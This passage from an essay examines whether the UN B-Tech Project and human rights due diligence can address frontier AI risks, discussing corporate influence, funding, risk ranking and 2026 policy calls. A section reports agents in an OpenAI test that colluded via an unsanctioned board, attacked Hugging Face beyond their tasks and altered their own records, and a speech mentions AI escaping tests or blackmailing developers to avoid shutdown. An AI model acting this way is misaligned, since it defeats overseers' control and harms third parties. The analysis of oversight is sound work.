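A more serious charge is that the compromise then delayed binding law. In 2014 the International Organisation of Employers opposed a treaty, arguing that it would distract from the Guiding Principles. But the Principles also gave legislators a model for laws such as France's 2017 due diligence law. It is unclear which effect has been larger.

The Human Rights Council later appointed Deva to the Working Group that promotes the Guiding Principles. Companies would be unlikely to have wanted this appointment if they controlled the process. Nissen (2016) welcomed Deva's emphasis on remedies from courts but thought his wider criticism risked losing too much of value.

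### Who takes part in B-Tech and who pays

These critics were writing about the Guiding Principles, and most of the events they describe happened before B-Tech began. Applying the charge of capture to B-Tech is an inference that needs evidence from the project itself.

Companies have their closest contact with the UN B-Tech Project through its Community of Practice. B-Tech asked each of the twelve companies in the 2021 group to nominate two people, attend every core session and send a senior executive to a yearly meeting with the High Commissioner. These commitments take staff time, but there is no fee. Because the group's work informs B-Tech's guidance, the companies contribute to a standard that others will use to judge them. The sessions are confidential, as B-Tech said at the launch.

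Some reliance on companies is hard to avoid, because outsiders often cannot see how a product fails or what a fix would involve. B-Tech also consulted outside experts, who attended as "critical friends". The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech Community of Practice host dialogue* describes a meeting B-Tech arranged at which UN human rights experts could question all twelve companies. But UN Today lists benefits for participants in B-Tech, including "a voice at the table" on regulation and a chance to build goodwill. The voice on regulation should worry critics more than the confidential meetings, because the companies would have to obey the resulting laws.

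UN Today describes the group as "the biggest tech companies" without naming any, so the 2021 list remains the best public guide to its membership, though it cannot show whether OpenAI or Anthropic joined later. Ten of the twelve companies on the list were American, and Ericsson and Vodafone were European. Pria Chetty, the head of Research ICT Africa, told B-Tech's July 2026 event that a product can comply fully where its makers designed it and still fail the community that receives it. Acceptance by a dozen Western companies is weak evidence about whether the approach prevents such failures.

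B-Tech's funding is less clear. UN Today's account of the project names no donors. The UN Human Rights Office as a whole depends on the UN's regular budget and on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments, but this does not show who pays for B-Tech. Swissnex's *Beyond Algorithms and Capital* reports that the network, a public body that promotes Swiss research and innovation abroad, supported B-Tech consultations in São Paulo and Seoul. It is still unclear whether any company pays for B-Tech's work, and a list of donors would settle this.

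More is publicly known about the organisations that helped with the generative AI papers. B-Tech led the work with support from BSR, Shift and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), according to GNI's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024). Shift is a non-profit that specialises in the Guiding Principles, and Ruggie chaired its board. GNI brings technology companies together with campaign groups, academics and investors, and gets part of its income from company dues.

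BSR has the clearest financial ties to business. Its members include more than 100 of the world's largest technology companies, among them Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025). BSR advertises membership at $20,000 to $47,000 a year, depending on a company's revenue. In 2023, the year of the papers, it earned $24.3 million from consulting, $9.1 million from dues and about $0.6 million from government contracts. By 2025 consulting income had fallen to $19.5 million, while dues were almost unchanged at $9.2 million. These figures cover every industry, so they do not show how much came from AI companies.

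BSR has a conflict of interest, but this would not necessarily weaken the guidance. BSR uses the three papers as the theoretical foundation for its advice to companies on generative AI, and B-Tech staff commented on that advice. A firm that sells human rights assessments benefits when the UN tells companies to carry them out, and would benefit more if governments made them compulsory. It has less reason to recommend that assessors be financially independent of the companies they assess. Any influence BSR had on B-Tech's papers is therefore more likely to show in what they recommend about independent verification than in how seriously they treat the risks.

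### What B-Tech has asked for that companies might resist

B-Tech's work on the risks in companies' business models is some evidence against corporate capture, because a captured project should mostly avoid public positions that companies dislike. B-Tech has also been preparing guidance on how investors can press companies to adopt business models that better respect rights. However, its paper on business models is weak evidence about the Community of Practice, because it was already circulating in August 2020, before the group existed.

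The generative AI papers are a better test because they came two years after the group began. In them, the UN B-Tech Project asked states for a smart mix of measures that included regulation and transparency requirements. Two months earlier, B-Tech had called for a similar mix of mandatory and voluntary measures in a statement that also cited Google and Microsoft as examples of good practice, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023). Both companies had belonged to the Community of Practice. The praise may have been deserved, but it is the kind of goodwill participants could hope for.

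The wider UN Human Rights Office has been blunter than B-Tech. Türk criticised "powerful tech giants" and the growth of corporate power at a UN forum in November 2025, according to UN News' *UN rights chief* (2025). His later demand for mandatory due diligence and outside verification went well beyond B-Tech's papers. The Office also helped run a consultation at which participants called for bans or moratoriums on AI uses incompatible with human rights. These were the participants' views, not B-Tech's position, but the Global Network Initiative, which has company members, was at least willing to publish them in *Governing AI Together*.

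A call for mandatory due diligence is weaker evidence against corporate capture than it seems, because many companies now support such laws. Muchlinski explains that a common rule puts competitors under the same burden and can replace a patchwork of reporting requirements. Liability is more contested. Business groups want "safe harbour" provisions, which would protect companies from lawsuits if they could prove they had carried out due diligence properly. The official commentary to Principle 17 warns companies not to assume that due diligence will automatically and fully absolve them. B-Tech is preparing a tool to help policymakers align regulation with the Guiding Principles, and endorsing a broad safe harbour in it would greatly strengthen the suspicion of capture.

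No equivalent of the ombudsman episode at B-Tech is publicly known. This is only mildly reassuring, because a proposal that staff dropped after a confidential session might leave no public record. Martens could reconstruct the earlier dispute because submissions to Ruggie from both supporters and critics were available online. B-Tech could allow the same check by publishing the drafts it shows to companies, the companies' comments and its replies.

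## Whether a human rights framework covers the risks of frontier AI

Human rights due diligence might be the wrong tool for the most extreme risks, even if every government made it compulsory. It starts from people whose rights are at risk, recognised kinds of harm, and the possibility of a remedy. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, may have no precedent. It might be impossible to identify the victims of a resulting catastrophe beforehand, and there might be no one left to compensate. A company could therefore carry out due diligence conscientiously and still overlook the worst harm its product might cause. This argument is about the method in the Guiding Principles, and extending it to B-Tech is a small inference, because B-Tech's advice uses the same method.

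B-Tech's taxonomy partly supports the argument, because it mostly covers present and imminent harms and acknowledges that later ones may be among the most serious. That limit was reasonable for a paper that companies were meant to use immediately. But a company that uses the taxonomy's ten rights as a checklist will not be prompted to consider loss of control.

### What the Guiding Principles require for harms that have not happened

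The Guiding Principles cover potential harms as well as actual ones, and they do not require a company to know who its victims will be. The makers of the image generator had to plan for harm to people in uploaded photographs, even though they could not know who those people would be. Human extinction would affect everyone alive, so the rights-holders are easy to identify. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life, which covers death from an uncontrolled AI system as much as death from a faulty car. The severity of a harm depends on its scale, its scope and whether it can be put right, and extinction gets the worst possible rating on all three.

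The critics have a stronger argument about remedy. BSR's guide follows the UN in defining mitigation as reducing the extent of a harm or the likelihood of a risk, and then remedying whatever harm remains. After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no court to order compensation and no company to pay it. The prospect of paying would also do little to make the company careful beforehand. The framework would lose remedy, one of its three pillars, and depend entirely on prevention.

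Somebody has to think of a failure before a company can prevent it, and consultation is of limited help with that. A company could ask the public how much risk they would accept in return for better medicines, and it should take the answer into account, but the public cannot tell it how likely an AI agent is to escape from a test environment. The Guiding Principles allow a company to consult security researchers as well, but they mainly call for expertise in human rights.

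Some people who worry about extinction also count the loss of everyone who would otherwise have been born. The Guiding Principles give little basis for counting this loss, since people who never exist are not rights-holders. The omission may not affect a company's priorities much, because the deaths of 8 billion living people would already put extinction at the top of any list ranked by severity.

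### Ranking a likely harm against a catastrophe

In an invented example, a company is about to release a general-purpose model, and its staff have identified two possible harms. They think there is a 90% chance that a welfare agency will use the model to check claims and wrongly stop payments to 1 million people, all of whom it could later repay in full. They also think there is a 0.1% chance that people will lose control of the model and all 8 billion will die.

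Multiplying the number of people by the likelihood gives the expected number affected:

- **Stopped payments:** 1,000,000 × 0.9 = 900,000
- **Loss of control:** 8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000

On these figures, the company should deal with loss of control first. Ranking by severity gives the same order, because the harm from loss of control is graver, affects more people and cannot be undone.

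The two methods give different answers when the chance of losing control is below about 0.011% (900,000 divided by 8 billion), the point at which the expected numbers are equal. At 0.001%, the expected number of deaths is 80,000, so ranking by expected numbers puts the stopped payments first. Ranking by severity alone would still put loss of control first, even if the chance were one in a trillion.

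Comparing expected numbers treats a death and a stopped payment as equally bad. If the company counted each death as 1,000 times worse than a stopped payment, the two harms would rank equally when the chance of losing control was about one in nine million. Ranking by severity alone puts any catastrophe someone can describe, however far-fetched, above every harm already happening. That is a good reason to include likelihood, as human rights practitioners usually do.

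The company then has to estimate how likely the harm is. If the experts it consults put the chance of losing control anywhere between 0.001% and 1%, the expected number of deaths could be anywhere from 80,000 to 80 million, so how the company ranks this risk depends on whom it believes. Ranking by severity requires less information, but someone still has to judge whether the model could escape human control at all and how far the damage would spread. The Guiding Principles cover how a company should use such estimates, but not how to produce them. The same is true of car safety, but engineers can estimate those risks from a long record of crashes, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

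The order in which a company addresses its harms matters only when it cannot address them all at once. A large AI developer can probably test a model's benefit decisions and its behaviour as an agent in the same month, so it would need a good reason for neglecting either.

### The worry that extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics have the opposite concern, that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future*, published in The Conversation, responds to an open letter that warned of a profound change in the history of life on Earth and called for public funding of technical safety research. It argued that the focus on extremes "crowds out important voices" on immediate risks, and that the call for technical research made social harms look like engineering projects. In Canada, two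 letters from artists and civil liberties organisations had received less attention.

The example above shows why this worry is reasonable. With 8 billion people in the calculation, a present harm takes priority only if the chance of catastrophe is tiny, which is hard to prove. A company could also use a distant danger as an excuse to postpone dull and expensive repairs. The article's evidence is thin, though, because unequal publicity for three letters does not show that work on catastrophic risk reduces the effort that goes into present harms. The same solution can also serve both, since an outside evaluator with access to a model could test it for discrimination as well as for a tendency to evade its limits.

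### Two attempts to join the approaches

In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) tried to cover human rights and catastrophic risks in the same risk assessment. They wrote for users of a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in January 2023. Their guidance explains how to find and reduce human rights harms and how to include catastrophic risks. They also adapted an official US scale for rating the size of an impact, adding factors that could make an outcome catastrophic for society.

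They gave two main reasons for treating the subjects together. Risks to individuals can amount to a catastrophe when they accumulate or affect many people at once. Catastrophes also tend to harm disadvantaged people most, so preventing one can prevent an injustice.

This guidance is now mainly of historical interest, since its examples of advanced AI include GPT-3 and DALL-E 2. It shows that one assessment can cover both kinds of risk, but also that the difficulty lay in measurement. Barrett and colleagues left for later versions how to measure whether a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals, and how to measure its potential to improve itself. A company would need both measurements to estimate the chance of losing control.

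In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Vyoma Raman, Camille Chabot and Betsy Popken started from the UN Guiding Principles. To try out their method, they had five AI models write headlines for news articles about Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 debate, that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating people's pets. The articles came from outlets across the political spectrum, and the researchers worded the instruction in 12 ways. They then considered two rights: access to information and freedom of thought.

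For access to information, they translated the Guiding Principles' criteria into things they could count:

- **Scale:** whether a headline said the claim was false, merely implied it, or left it uncorrected
- **Likelihood:** how often each of these happened
- **Scope:** whether an uncorrected headline named Haitians, immigrants or migrants

Overall, 53.3% of the headlines said that the claim was false, 28.2% implied that it was and 18.5% did neither. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left the claim uncorrected least often, in 13.8% of its headlines, and Llama 4 Maverick most often, in 24.8%. But 72.8% of Claude's uncorrected headlines mentioned Haitians, the highest rate of the five models. A newsroom choosing between models would have to decide whether having fewer failures makes up for their being more likely to single out a minority. The results were milder for freedom of thought, where the models significantly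 strengthened the original headline's political slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%.

These numbers are rough because the researchers labelled most headlines automatically by keyword, which matched human judgement about 79% of the time. Small differences between models therefore mean little. The study also covers only one news story and models that their makers have since replaced. It is useful because it shows that engineers can design a test based on a right and run it.

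The method is less suited to assessing loss of control, because it begins with a particular use of a model, such as writing headlines, and a model could escape control before anyone has put it to use. The researchers also do not measure reversibility, because it depends on who is using the model and how. They assess it separately, for instance by asking whether an editor would catch a mistake. Irreversibility is a large part of what makes a catastrophe so severe, and there may be no one in an editor's position to catch the mistake.

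### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

A much smaller failure of control occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack software. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, published these figures in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, and some joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

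No customer had misused anything, so B-Tech's guidance on end-use would not have helped much. The general steps of due diligence would still have applied, because the Guiding Principles cover a company's own activities, and running a test is one of them. Each step also needed something that human rights staff could not have supplied alone:

| Step | What human rights staff could contribute | What needs model testing or security expertise |
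|---|---|---|
| Assess | Ask who outside the company could suffer if the agents got out | Find out whether the agents can get out, work together or ignore the limits of their task |
| Act | Press for a senior manager with the authority to stop the test | Build isolation that holds and a shutdown that works |
| Track | Follow up with anyone affected and check that reports reach managers | Monitor thousands of agents and detect tampering with the records |
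| Communicate | Make sure that those affected hear promptly and the public learns enough | Explain what happened and give outside investigators usable access |
| Remedy | Open a complaint channel and arrange compensation where people lost out | Establish which systems and whose data the agents reached |

Assessment is the most doubtful step. Human rights belong to people, and the agents' immediate target was a company. A rights assessment would rightly cover the privacy of Hugging Face's users, but it might rate an incident that hurt few of them as minor. Safety researchers worry more that hundreds of agents cooperated to get round the limits their developer had set. Their cooperation may be a warning of much worse harm later, and recognising that warning takes technical knowledge.

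Tracking was also harder than in an ordinary business because the agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The image generator's makers had to interpret their complaint figures with care, but they did not have to consider whether the generator had altered them.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the activities that led to the breach began in May, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Continuous due diligence should in principle have given OpenAI about two months to notice a problem, but only if somebody was watching the agents closely enough to see it. OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions.

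The investigation also shows what independent verification involves. Three people worked at OpenAI for six days in total and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. These were so many and so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that the report had lost nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the text. The investigators acknowledged that some of their drafting decisions were affected by the wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

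The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Principle 21 is much weaker, requiring only that a company publish enough for outsiders to judge its response. Even with a well-written public report on the attack, outsiders would have to take the company's word for most of it.

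Due diligence can cover loss of control, so the critics' conclusion is too strong if it means that the process must overlook it. But a company that assigned due diligence only to its human rights team would probably miss the risk, and neither the Guiding Principles nor the taxonomy specifies which tests that team should request.

### Türk's speech and the call for a moratorium

On 7 September 2026 Türk told the Human Rights Council that he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity". He said that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful" (Raja 2026, *UN*). He wanted "cast-iron guarantees" of safety. At a minimum, he said, the countries that host AI or belong to its supply chain should agree on red lines that no one may cross. He called for independent verification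 and closer cooperation on security within the industry, and also raised AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

Türk, who heads the office that runs B-Tech, thus treats extinction as a human rights concern, so it would be unfair to accuse the Office of ignoring it. He did not say where the red lines should fall or how anyone would detect a breach. His letter to governments and developers a week later was more specific about verification, but the tests remain a job for technical specialists.

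Red lines already had support from people concerned with either kind of harm. A 2025 open letter asked governments to agree on them by the end of 2026 and listed both engineered pandemics and systematic human rights violations among the dangers, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that on 22 September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

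On 29 September, campaigners went further and demanded an immediate halt to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI. They also want investors to stop financing frontier models. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* puts the number of signatories at more than 60, and Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces their statement. The signatories work on subjects such as digital rights, labour rights and racial justice. They cite expert warnings of an existential threat, as well as fraud, surveillance, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs.

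The moratorium would last until governments and companies had met five conditions:

- independent assessment of models before release, including proof that people can contain them and shut them down
- disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests
- mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence, with civil and criminal liability for companies and their executives
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as self-improvement that could outrun containment
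- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

Due diligence is one of five conditions, and containment falls under another. The signatories evidently do not expect a human rights process alone to keep a model under control, and the critics make a similar point. But the signatories expect the process to address harms that containment cannot prevent, since a perfectly contained model can still help a welfare agency cut off benefits to the wrong people.

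Agreement about the danger has not produced much trust between digital rights advocates and AI companies. Two weeks before the moratorium call, Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) attacked industry leaders who were calling for a pause. Evan Greer, who directs the American digital rights group, said that unregulated AI threatened human rights "if not humanity itself". But she did not want the companies that had raised the alarm to write the rules, and she opposed any policy that would undermine open source models or entrench the largest firms. A strict moratorium on frontier models could conflict with her support for open source, because it would presumably apply to open source models too.

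*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters from July to October 2026. One, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to help secure more time to deal with emerging risks. Another, on human rights, had 84 signatories, mostly academics, civil society groups and technical experts from outside the West. The other two came from evaluators and think tanks and dealt with independent testing. All four letters expressed concern about the pace of AI and supported independent oversight, but their organisers had worked separately and relatively few people signed more than one. Pielemeier runs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind the human rights letter, so he has an interest in cooperation, but the small overlap in signatories reflects poorly on his own side too.

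The two camps now agree on much of what they want from governments, especially outside checks on the companies. They have made less progress on combining their methods, which would involve deciding how likely a loss of control must be before it takes priority over a harm already happening, and which tests a human rights assessment of a frontier model must include.
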